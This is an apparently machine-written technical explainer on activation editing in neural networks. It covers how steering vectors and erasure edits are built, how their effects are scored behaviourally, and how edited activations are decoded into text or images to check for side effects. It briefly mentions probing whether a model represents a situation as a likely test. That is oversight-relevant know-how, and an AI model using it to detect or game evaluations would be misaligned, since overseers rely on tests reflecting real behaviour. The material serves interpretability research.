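# Checking what activation edits change by decoding them back into images or text

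## Activation edits and how they are decoded

An activation edit is a deliberate change to the numbers inside a neural network while it is running. Researchers use these edits to make a language model refuse more or fewer requests, to remove a person's gender from the numbers that represent their biography, or to test whether a pattern inside an image classifier represents "sky". They usually judge an edit by what the network does next. They can also decode the edited numbers into something a person can inspect, such as a sentence, a picture or a verbal description, and compare it with what the unedited numbers decode to. This comparison is easy to misread because of the nature of the numbers.

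### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes on another list. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate activation for each token at each layer. An edit changes the activation at a chosen layer and token position, which together are called the edit site. In image networks, the position is in the picture rather than the text. Some text models average the lists for all the tokens into a single list, called an embedding, that represents the whole passage.

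Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the usual place to edit is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel between layers: every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. If h₀ is the list that represents a token at the start, then after layer ℓ

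h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added).

Each layer adds to a list of numbers, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever layer 5 adds is still there at layer 20, unless a layer in between adds its negative. So an edit at layer 12 can affect every layer after it.

The individual entries of the stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A direction might carry meaning, where a direction is a fixed combination of entries such as "a little more of the first number, a lot less of the ninth". The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions. To measure how much of a concept an activation h contains, one multiplies h and the concept's direction s entry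 by entry and adds up the products. The result is the projection, written ⟨h,s⟩.

The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the list for "queen" is roughly the list for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector. This example slightly overstates how well such arithmetic works. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of embeddings reached 75% accuracy on analogies like this but fell below 30% on a larger test. The survey also describes an earlier experiment on a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Simple linear readouts could tell white discs from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when they were used to tell "my disc" from "your disc". The network encoded discs linearly by owner rather than by colour, so an edit along a "white" direction may not make the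 intended change.

Some concepts don't lie along a line. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, and adding one fixed vector to every point on the circle moves most of them off it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) sums up the evidence about right: transformer language models almost certainly don't represent every concept as a clean direction, but directions approximate some concepts well enough to be useful. Activation editing relies on these approximate directions.

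### Adding, erasing and switching

The most common way to find a direction needs only averages. Collect inputs that show the concept and inputs that don't, run the network on both, and subtract one mean activation from the other:

v = mean(h, concept present) − mean(h, concept absent).

This difference of means does not need much data. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering language models, worked with 72 examples of each kind per concept. Write v for the difference itself, which serves as a steering vector, and s for the same direction rescaled to length 1. The three edits, in the form that Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, give them, are then:

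- add: h + αv, where the number α sets the strength
- erase: h − ⟨h,s⟩s
- switch: h − 2⟨h,s⟩s

If an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and s = (1, 0), so that the first number carries the concept, then the projection is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Adding αv = 2s gives (5, 4). Erasing subtracts 3s and leaves (0, 4). Switching subtracts 6s and gives (−3, 4), the mirror image of the original.

Adding shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the concept was there before. Erasing and switching depend on the activation and do nothing if the projection is already zero. The size of α is chosen by trial and error. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds steering vectors at every token position in layer 12 of the language model Qwen, scaling a unit-length vector by the median length of the activations there. At α = 1, the added vector is therefore about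 as long as a typical activation. In the toy case, where h has length 5, a shift of that size would give (8, 4), a large change.

The erasing and switching formulas work only if s has length 1. With s = (2, 0), the projection is 6, so erasing subtracts 6 × (2, 0) and gives (−9, 4) instead of (0, 4). Zero also has to be a sensible value for "no concept". If the first number were normally around 10, setting it to 0 would produce an extreme activation instead of a neutral one. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that, among edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, the erasing formula is the smallest that removes the linear correlation with the concept. Their proof covers only standardised activations, which have an average of zero, equal spread in every direction and no correlations between directions.

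The name "switch" is also a little too strong. The formula replaces a concept with its opposite, which makes sense for a direction that runs between two groups, such as from male to female biographies. Reflecting an activation along a plain "cat" direction makes it as un-catlike as it was catlike, but there is no reason the result should be a dog.

In all three results the second number stayed at 4. It is tempting to conclude that the edit left everything else alone, but suppose the network represents a second concept along t = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1 and partly overlaps with s:

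| Edit | Activation | Projection on s | Projection on t |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| add 2s | (5, 4) | 5 | 6.2 |
| erase s | (0, 4) | 0 | 3.2 |
| switch s | (−3, 4) | −3 | 1.4 |

The edit changed the second concept every time, even though it wasn't the target. Overlaps like this may be normal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers. Researchers have not established this for large language models. If it holds, the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles, so an edit along one will disturb others at least slightly. Whether the disturbance is large enough to matter has to be tested, which is one reason to examine the edited activation itself.

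### Sparse autoencoders

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, in which each entry is the strength of one "feature" and nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's strength and adds the results to approximate h. Sparse autoencoders for small models have some 16,000 to 65,000 features, according to *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024). A person or a language model then has to work out what each feature represents.

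To edit with a sparse autoencoder, one changes an entry of z and decodes. The approximation is never perfect, though, so simply putting the decoded list in place of h would change the activation even if z stayed as it was. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which deals with models that turn images and instructions into actions, avoids this by adding only the difference:

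h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z).

Here z′ is the changed list, and the reconstruction error drops out. For a linear decoder, setting the strength zᵢ of a feature with direction dᵢ to zero gives h − zᵢdᵢ, which closely resembles the erasing formula above.

Checking an edit requires a decoder that turns an activation into an image, a text or a verbal description. The word "decoder" also has another meaning. The decoder of a sparse autoencoder returns an activation, which is another list of numbers that nobody can read. Bhalla and colleagues use "decoder" in this second sense for several other methods too, and judge the edits by the text that the language model then writes.

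### The decoding comparison

Let enc(x) be the activation that the network produces at the edit site for an input x, let f be the edit, and let dec be a decoder. The check compares

dec(f(enc(x))) with dec(enc(x)).

The method runs the network on x up to the edit site, copies the activation and decodes the copy unedited. It then applies the edit, decodes again and compares the two outputs. The first expression is essentially how *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) defines a "string counterfactual", the text that corresponds to an edited embedding. The second is the no-edit reconstruction. Comparing the decoded edit with x itself would be a mistake, because the decoder introduces changes of its own.

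Avitan and colleagues edited the gender in embeddings of short biographies, either erasing it with a method called LEACE or moving it towards the other gender with one called MiMiC, and decoded the results into text. In one original biography, Barry Wax, a lawyer in Florida, made a "Super Lawyers" list for 2017–2018. After an edit from male to female, the decoded text is about a Ms. Wax. It also gives the year as 2016 and has her practising labour law, real estate, bankruptcy and family law, none of which the original mentions. We can't tell from the original whether the edit introduced family law, perhaps because the network associates it with women, or the decoder made it up. Avitan and colleagues report that their decoder often alters numbers and place names even without an edit, so the wrong year, at least, seems to come from the decoder.

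They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a language model predicts a text, and nearly all the apparent effect of editing gender came from the decoder. With Mistral 7B as the measuring model, perplexity averaged 22.62 for the original biographies, 18.17 for the decoded but unedited ones, and between 18.29 and 19.14 for the three versions of the edit. The edits therefore made the biographies very slightly less predictable than the unedited reconstructions. Using the originals as the baseline would misleadingly suggest that the edits made them noticeably more predictable. With GPT-2 as the measuring model, decoding alone cut perplexity in half, from 104.67 to 52.58, and the edits shifted it by less than four points in either direction.

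Randomness in the decoder can also make the decoded images differ. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) decodes the activations of image classifiers with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise, so two runs on the same activation would give different images. *FeatInv* therefore decodes the edited and unedited activations from the same random seed, repeats this with several seeds, and takes the median difference at each pixel.

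All this would matter less if each activation belonged to exactly one input, since a perfect decoder would then simply find it. But networks throw information away as they go. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, take this as their starting point and define the content of an activation h as the set of inputs that the network represents in nearly the same way:

{ x : D(enc(x), h) ≤ ε },

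where D is a measure of distance and ε a small threshold. Whatever these inputs have in common is what the activation contains, and whatever varies among them is what the network has dropped. They trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. At one point in the network, all the inputs in the set shared both the letter and its count. One layer later they still shared the count, but the letter "g" had become interchangeable with "c" or "m".

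A decoder that must write out a complete string at that later point has to put some letter there, but the activation barely constrains which one, so the letter comes from whatever the decoder learned in training. A single decoded sentence or picture therefore doesn't show which details came from the activation and which the decoder filled in. Huang and colleagues deal with this by generating many candidate inputs and re-encoding each one, which means passing it through the original network to check whether its activation is close to h.

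The no-edit reconstruction removes only the part of this filler that is the same in both decodings. Suppose the toy network takes three numbers as input, keeps the first two and drops the third. Every input of the form (3, 4, anything) then gives h = (3, 4). Suppose also that in the decoder's training data the third number was usually 7 when the first was positive and −7 when it was negative. The decoder will turn (3, 4) into (3, 4, 7), and the switched activation (−3, 4) into (−3, 4, −7). The comparison shows two changes, but the edit changed only the first number. The decoder supplied the third, which the activation never held. Ms. Wax's family law could be an example of this, and Avitan and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate the effects of the edit from those of an imperfect decoder. The problem is worse when an edited activation matches no real input.

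Decoding also requires training a separate decoder for each layer of each network, which took Neukirch and colleagues 45 to 60 hours per decoder on two graphics processors. Letting the network run on from the edited activation takes very little computation by comparison. Both routes start from the same list of numbers, f(enc(x)). The network's output depends only on what the remaining layers do with that list, and Barez and colleagues warn that an edit can produce the desired behaviour while changing several features at once or working through an unintended pathway. A decoding might expose such changes, but it might also introduce some of its own. A picture is clearly useful for an image classifier, which outputs only labels, but the benefit of decoding is less obvious for a language model, which already answers in words. The open question is whether comparing the two decodings reveals anything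 about an edit that the network's output does not.

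## What a change in behaviour shows about an edit

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to a language model's activations and the model starts answering English words with Spanish ones. The vector's direction may have had little to do with the change, since a large enough push in many directions might do the same. Even if the direction matters, the edit may only have made some Spanish words more likely, without creating the internal "translate into Spanish" setting that the model has when a prompt asks for Spanish. These are three separate claims: the output changed, the effect is specific to the direction, and the model now computes from the new value. Most evaluations of edits test only the first.

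### Scoring the output

The simplest score is a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses before and after an edit. If every question has two fixed answers, researchers can get a finer score from the logits, the raw numbers that a model assigns to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. They subtract one answer's logit from the other's and measure how far the edit moves the difference. Free text is harder to score. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) used classifiers, each a model that rated text from 0 to 1 for one quality, such as formality or politeness.

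Other evaluations give the text to a second language model along with a marking scheme. In AXBENCH, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the edited model answers ten ordinary instructions for each of 500 concepts, and does so at 14 different steering strengths. The judge gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it works in the concept, for how well it relates to the instruction, and for fluency. With marks a, b and c, the overall score is their harmonic mean,

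3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which counts as zero if any of the marks is zero. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. An answer that goes on fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question gets nothing. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best strength and the other five to score it, so a method can't win by picking whichever strength happens to suit the test questions.

Steering scored well below prompting on this scheme. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, against 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.165 for sparse autoencoder features. The best steering method, which learns its direction by training, reached 0.543. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. These scores date from early 2025, so newer methods may well do better. They cover two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and prompting was further ahead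 on the larger one.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each direction detects its concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Difference of means scored 0.942 and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scored 0.940. The same probes scored only 0.098 when used as steering vectors. So a model does not necessarily respond to a direction that detects a concept well.

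The marking scheme covers only whether a steered answer mentions the bridge, addresses the question and reads well. An answer that does all three gets full marks even if the edit also made the model ruder. Someone would have to think of rudeness and score it separately to detect that change.

An edit that works on average can also have the opposite effect on many individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, tested difference-of-means vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat. It used 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. On average the vectors pushed the model towards the intended answer, but for about a third of the questions they pushed it the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

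Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions. Differences that point in dissimilar directions partly cancel when averaged. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and for the least steerable, more than four times as long. Steering was also more reliable when the activations with and without the behaviour formed two distinct clusters along the vector. Both findings are correlations from one older model answering multiple-choice questions.

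The thesis also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Their average effects were still similar, and behaviours that were hard to change with one vector were usually hard to change with the others. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and some kinds of vector tended to succeed where others failed. So two vectors with the same average score can have different effects on the model.

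Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* tested three methods on up to 36 models and found that many didn't improve and some got worse. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) reported that many behaviours couldn't be steered at any layer or strength. So even the claim that an edit changes the output as intended holds only for the model and kind of question tested. An average effect is weak evidence for that claim without the share of cases in which the edit had the opposite effect.

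### Is the effect specific to the direction?

An edit may change a model's behaviour because of its size rather than its direction. Adding other vectors of the same length tests for this. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this test on Function Vectors, steering vectors that make a model carry out a task.

To make a Function Vector, researchers start with a prompt that shows ten examples of a task, such as dog → perro and cat → gato, followed by a new word. They then shuffle the answers, so that dog goes with gato and cat with perro, and the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. The researchers look for the heads whose output from the correct prompts, when inserted into the shuffled ones, most helps the model give the right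 answer. The Function Vector combines the average outputs of the best heads at the last token. Adding it to the last token of a shuffled prompt, at one layer, should restore the right answer.

For each model, Shih and colleagues chose one setting in which this worked well: changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating from English to Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. On 64 new prompts, they measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. An effect of 0 means no improvement over the unedited shuffled prompt. An effect of 1 is the average gain from copying the correct prompt's activations into the last token at the chosen layer and every later one. This copying made both models pick the right answer every time. "Natural change" in the table means the difference between the correct and the shuffled prompt's activations at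 the chosen layer.

| Edit at the last token | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Function Vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Another task's Function Vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| The prompt's own natural change, stretched to the same length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, stretched to the same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
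| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function Vector, shrunk to the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked, so the effect is specific to that direction, at least among the five tested. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task did at least as well as the task's own vector, and a random direction gave about a third of the effect. Without the equal-length controls, both Function Vectors would have looked like the same kind of success. The task, layer and strength also differ between the two columns, so the result doesn't show that Llama models are generally more selective than Qwen models.

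The last two rows test whether the Function Vector recreates the activation that the model naturally has when it does the task. If it did, copying in the real activation should work, and so should a Function Vector of natural size, but neither had any real effect. The vectors that did work were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen (210.80 against 2.74) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.22 against 0.78). So these edits don't restore the activation that the correct prompt would have produced. An activation changed that much may also be unlike anything in a decoder's training data.

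This result is narrow because copying one activation at one layer leaves all the earlier tokens unchanged, so the later layers still draw on the shuffled examples. The model may store the task at other positions, spread it over several activations or compute it later. Shih and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They also acknowledge that they studied one task and layer per model, selected because steering was effective there.

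Researchers tested whether the network turns the steering vector into a lasting representation of the task. Using four word tasks, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had converted it into something else, the effect should have survived the subtraction. It disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. Another test showed that the vector isn't a general signal for "the correct answer". They gave the right answer one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unedited Qwen followed the assigned labels 93% of the time, but the effect of steering did not switch with them, and part of it stayed attached to the same literal label.

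### Different vectors with the same effect

In Qwen, several directions improved the answers about equally. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that something like this is unavoidable, and that behaviour can never single out one vector as the right one. Suppose the later layers of a tiny network reduce an activation (h₁, h₂) to the score h₁ + h₂. Adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (5, −3) would each raise the score by 2, so no test of the output could show which vector was added.

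The general version uses a matrix J, the Jacobian, which holds the rate at which each logit responds to each entry of the activation. For a small edit, adding αv changes the logits by roughly αJv. If there is a direction v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ would do, which makes infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is right, but it holds only approximately, for small edits, and the Function Vectors that worked were far larger than natural changes. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The argument requires a direction that has no effect on any prompt, and such a direction isn't guaranteed to exist, because a language model has far more logits than activation entries.

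Venkatesh and Kurapath try to fill this gap by measuring how many directions the activations vary in. For 200 prompts, they found about 60 in Llama, out of 4,096. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't span more than 200 directions in any network. And a direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that they have not verified the connection between variation and effect on the output.

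Their experiments are more useful than the proof, though perhaps not for the reason they give. They steered two models towards five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector. The classifier scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally treat as negligible. However, the added vector had length 1, which may be small compared with an unscaled steering vector. They also compared vectors made by two different methods. One pair pointed in partly opposite directions and still got similar scores, but that would also happen if neither vector changed the scores much.

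However, adding the perpendicular vector, which was supposed to make no difference, changed Qwen's logits about as much as steering did. For this test the added vector was as long as the steering vector. Steering towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 40.9. For truthfulness the distances were 113.1 and 118.2.

Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this result in their favour, because replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the logits even more. In Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved them only 0.67 to 0.73 times as much. But a replacement is a bigger edit, because it removes one vector and adds another at roughly a right angle to it, which makes the total change √2 ≈ 1.41 times as long. We would therefore expect a ratio of about 1/1.41 = 0.71 even if the perpendicular directions were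 no different from any others. In Llama the ratios were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so the perpendicular directions may have less effect than others in that model.

The experiments support the claim that a classifier can give two edits the same score even though they change the model's output in different ways. This is a weakness of the score that examining the output more closely would fix. The stronger claim, that some differences between edits don't appear in any output, remains unproven for large edits to real models.

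### Computing from the edited value

Testing whether a model computes from an edited value requires knowing what it should compute. Shih and colleagues therefore built a task with an exact rule. The model starts in one of eight states, reads a list of moves and writes down the state after each move. In one version, the states behave like the quaternion units ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, and each move multiplies the current state from the left. The model can work out the letter from the moves in any order, but it has to track the sign, which depends on the order. For example, i·j = k but j·i = −k. A second version uses the eight symmetries of a square, which also have a sign-like part.

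They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out these running states, with the sign as a separate token. The edit changes the layer-12 activation at that token by adding the average activation for the opposite sign minus the average for the actual one. The change is confined to 16 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, hence "rank-16". The written text stays the same, but if the model has written k, the edit should make it continue as though it had written −k.

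Say the next move is i. From k the correct result is i·k = −j, and from −k it is i·(−k) = j. The model's next sign agreed with the edited state in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 91% for the square. Edits of the same rank in random or perpendicular directions managed about 2%. (Guessing would give 50%, but a model that ignores the edit and does the original sum correctly scores close to zero.)

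In this example, an edit that just pushed the model towards "plus" would also have passed. The move-swap control tests for this by keeping the edited state and changing the next move. From −k, the move i leads to j, which is plus, but the move j leads to j·(−k) = −i, which is minus, so a fixed push can't get both right. The model's answers changed with the move, matching the result of the actual move more often than the result of the other one, by 57 percentage points for the quaternions and 68 for the square.

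Another possibility is that the edit inserts the next answer along with the state. To check, Shih and colleagues copied in an activation from a real run that had passed through the edited state but then continued to the opposite sign. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases and the copied run's continuation in the rest.

These controls don't rule out the possibility that the model computed from the original state and then reversed the sign of its answer. A minus sign carries through any multiplication, so this would give exactly the same results for both the quaternions and the square. It seems the less likely explanation, since the edit only replaces the typical activation for one written sign with that for the other. Blocking a single attention connection, from the edited token to the place where the model produces the next sign, also removed 94% of the effect for the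 quaternions. For the square, the effect was spread over more connections, and blocking four removed 69% of it.

The effect also lasted when the model wrote its own running states. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, the final answer followed the edit in 72% of the quaternion runs and 85% of the square ones. For the step right after the edit, the quaternion version reached 66%, below the 70% target set in advance. The main result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

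Of three versions of the Qwen model, only the one trained to write running states followed the edit. The other two, the original model without fine-tuning and a version trained to give only the final state, stayed at chance. Yet a simple linear readout recovered the written sign from the activation with perfect accuracy in all three. A decoder could therefore correctly turn "plus" into "minus" for every version, and its output would not show that two of them don't use the value.

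Similar success rates are also poor evidence that two edits make similar changes. On the quaternion task, a Function Vector produced the desired next sign in 64% of cases, not far below the rank-16 edit's 80%. But the Function Vector's change was about twice as large, and only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the other edit used. Later layers might still convert one change into the other, so this doesn't prove that the model handles them differently.

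Behavioural tests can therefore support even the strongest claim, that the model computes from the new value. The evidence here was what the model wrote next, given moves the experimenters could vary. This test needed a concept with a known rule and a model trained to use it. Arithmetic or board-game positions might also work, but politeness doesn't, because nobody can say what a model should compute next from being slightly more polite. For concepts like politeness, behavioural tests can show that the output changed and, when compared with equal-length edits in other directions, that the direction of the edit mattered.

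## Setting up a decoding check

Decoding an edited activation could reveal changes that no behavioural score covers. But decoded texts and images differ in many ways, and anyone who examines enough of them will find some pattern. The value of the comparison therefore depends mostly on what researchers decide before decoding and what else they decode alongside the edited activations.

### 1. Write down the expected changes

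The researcher first writes down which attribute the edit should change, which ones should stay the same, and how much change in those would count as a side effect. For an edit from male to female biographies, the researcher might predict that gender changes in at least 70% of decodings, while profession changes at most 5 percentage points more often than without the edit.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set limits like these for behavioural tests. A steered model could lose at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy on three standard question sets. For each limit, Raj picked the steering strength that changed the target behaviour most while staying within the limit, then tested that strength, unchanged, on new questions. The whole confidence interval for the loss had to stay within the limit, so a noisy measurement couldn't pass by luck. On the new questions, 37.5% of the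 edits chosen under the 1-point limit still worked and stayed within it, compared with 72.7% for 3 points and 76.8% for 5.

The low figure for the 1-point limit may be due more to the sample size than to steering. With 1,500 questions, the interval extends beyond 1 point once an edit changes roughly one answer in twenty, even if it corrects as many answers as it spoils. Testing such edits against a 1-point limit requires a larger sample.

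Listing what should stay the same also takes some imagination. In *SteerCheck*, a procedure for auditing steering vectors, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to make a model stick to the facts when a user gets them wrong. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a mistaken user and one with a user who was right. The vector improved the score for mistaken users in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for users who were right, so the model may just have become more inclined to disagree. The equivalent check for the male-to-female edit would be to apply it to some biographies of women, which it should leave unchanged.

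No list will be complete. Raj found that edits within the limits on the three question sets could still damage abilities that those sets didn't cover. Here decoding has a real attraction, because one can read the outputs without knowing what to look for. Avitan and colleagues did this systematically by computing, for every word w,

log [ frequency of w in edited decodings / frequency of w in no-edit reconstructions ].

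A word that appears 30 times per 10,000 words after the edit and 10 times without it scores log 3 ≈ 1.1. With thousands of words in the vocabulary, some will score highly by chance, so it is safer to look for surprising words in one half of the inputs and test them on the other half.

### 2. Choose a decoder

The first attempts to turn activations back into inputs used images. Neukirch and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2009 that searched for inputs that strongly activate a chosen unit. By 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained a separate network to turn the features of AlexNet, an early image classifier, directly into a picture. This network always produced the same picture for a given activation, although many pictures could have caused that activation. Newer decoders usually sample from the possible inputs instead.

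There are now roughly four kinds of decoder, and De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared all four on one language model, Qwen3.6-27B, in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They ran each decoder's text through the model and subtracted the model's average activation from both the original activation and the new ones. They then measured the cosine similarity between the original and the closest new activation. They subtracted the average because activations tend to share a large common part, which can hide their differences. For example, (100, 3, 4) and (100, −3, −4) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but if the average is (100, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions.

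The simplest decoder is a lookup, which runs the network over a large collection of real texts or images, stores the activations, and returns the examples whose activations are nearest to the edited one. It can't make up a sentence because it returns only real examples. But a real text also contains material unrelated to the activation, and the collection may not include a good match. With 10 million tokens of web text, the best match averaged 0.60. Each doubling of the collection added about 0.025, so reaching 0.80 at that rate would take about 250 times as much text. Lookup is also an imprecise way to compare two activations, since a small edit may leave the nearest text unchanged or replace it with one on a different subject.

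Another approach, input optimisation, starts with arbitrary pixels or words and changes them until the network's activation is close to the target. It needs no training and works at any layer, but the search has to start again for every activation and can end in gibberish that happens to match. It is also slow. Two such methods for text, GCG and EPO, took 82 and 280 times as much GPU time per activation as generating 64 texts with a trained decoder.

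A learned inverter is a model trained to reconstruct the input that produced an activation. Training takes most of the compute, and each decoding afterwards is quick. The output is fluent, so details the inverter has filled in are harder to spot. De Schamphelaere and colleagues added a second round of training that rewarded their inverter when its text, run through the original model, produced an activation similar to the target. The inverter reached 0.80 with one attempt and 0.87 with the best of 64.

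For 6.5% of the sparse autoencoder features that Huang and colleagues tested, even this inverter failed to produce a text that activated the feature in 64 attempts. Its texts were also more alike than those from lookup, so they may show only some of the inputs that fit an activation. Huang and colleagues built inverters for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found interpreting the samples by hand laborious. *InverseScope* extended the approach to models of up to 14 billion parameters.

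The fourth kind writes a description instead of an input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text. A description earns a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Such a decoder can describe things that no input contains, such as a plan to end the next line of a poem with "rabbit". It also makes false claims, usually on the right theme. Given a text about a dynasty, for example, it may name a king whom the text never mentions. Its descriptions are harder to check than an inverter's text, because running a description through the original network gives the activation for reading that description, not the activation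 it describes. The score therefore comes from the second trained model, which may rebuild the activation well from wording that would mislead a person.

Some describers answer questions about an activation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents one that accepts activations from any layer, as well as differences between two activations, so the edit itself could be the input. Questions make scoring easy, since one can ask directly for the person's profession. But Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, point out that these decoders read the activation and compose the answer in a single step. If the answer is wrong, nobody can tell whether the decoder failed to read the profession or lost it while answering, and a right answer may be a good guess. They instead have an inverter write a text without knowing the question, and a separate model answer from that text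 alone. One can then inspect the text, although a detail missing from it may still be present in the activation.

An inverter seems the best choice for an attribute that is explicit in the input, such as profession, with lookup as a low-effort second check that produces different errors. A describer makes more sense when the edit concerns something that isn't explicit in the input, such as whether the model represents the situation as a likely test.

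Several of these decoders discard the activation's length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, while De Schamphelaere and colleagues' inverter and the decoder in *Activation Oracles* rescale it to suit the decoder's own activations. Such a decoder treats (3, 4) and (6, 8) as the same activation, so it can't detect an edit that only makes an activation longer, even if the network responds to that edit. As an added vector gets longer, the edited activation also points closer to that vector's direction, until the decoder describes little besides the vector.

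### 3. Choose where to read

Suppose someone adds a "Paris" vector to an activation and decodes the result before any later layer processes it. If the decoder writes about Paris, this shows that it can detect the vector, but the vector might still have no effect on the later layers.

Reading at a later layer has limited benefit, because the residual stream carries the added vector along. Suppose h = (3, 4) and the edit adds (2, 0). The layers in between would normally add (1, 1), but after the edit they add (1, 3). The later activation is then (4, 5) without the edit and (6, 7) with it. The difference is (2, 2), of which (2, 0) is the original vector. Subtracting that vector before decoding leaves (4, 7) to compare with (4, 5), and the remaining difference of (0, 2) is the network's own response. Shih and colleagues subtracted their vectors this way to test behaviour, and the same method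 should work for decoding. It can mislead if the later layers have already removed part of the vector, because subtracting all of it then leaves a negative amount.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* shows that the choice of layer matters. When the experimenters added a concept at layer 12, the decoder's descriptions included it more reliably for activations from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, even though the decoder was trained only on layer 24. The decoder may mostly have been detecting the added vector itself, which makes up a smaller share of the residual stream as later layers add to it. Or the later layers may have turned the concept into something the decoder describes less well. The reporting rates alone don't distinguish these explanations.

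It is cleaner to read at a later token that never received the vector. Any information about the edit found there must have come through the network's own computation. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used this setup to test whether models can report a "pain" direction. Ferrara added the direction while a model read a task and wrote an answer, then asked whether anything had changed in a new turn whose tokens were left unedited. A linear probe on the last token before the reply distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy.

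Some of that could have come from the wording of the answer, which the edit had altered. Whenever a decoder is applied after the model has written something, it may pick up the new words instead of the edit. To measure how much the words alone reveal, Ferrara ran the altered text through the model again without any vector. Ferrara also trained an adapter, a small addition to the model, on transcripts whose wording was the same whichever direction had been active. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the adapter learned to identify the active direction on every new task, so the later tokens carried information beyond their wording.

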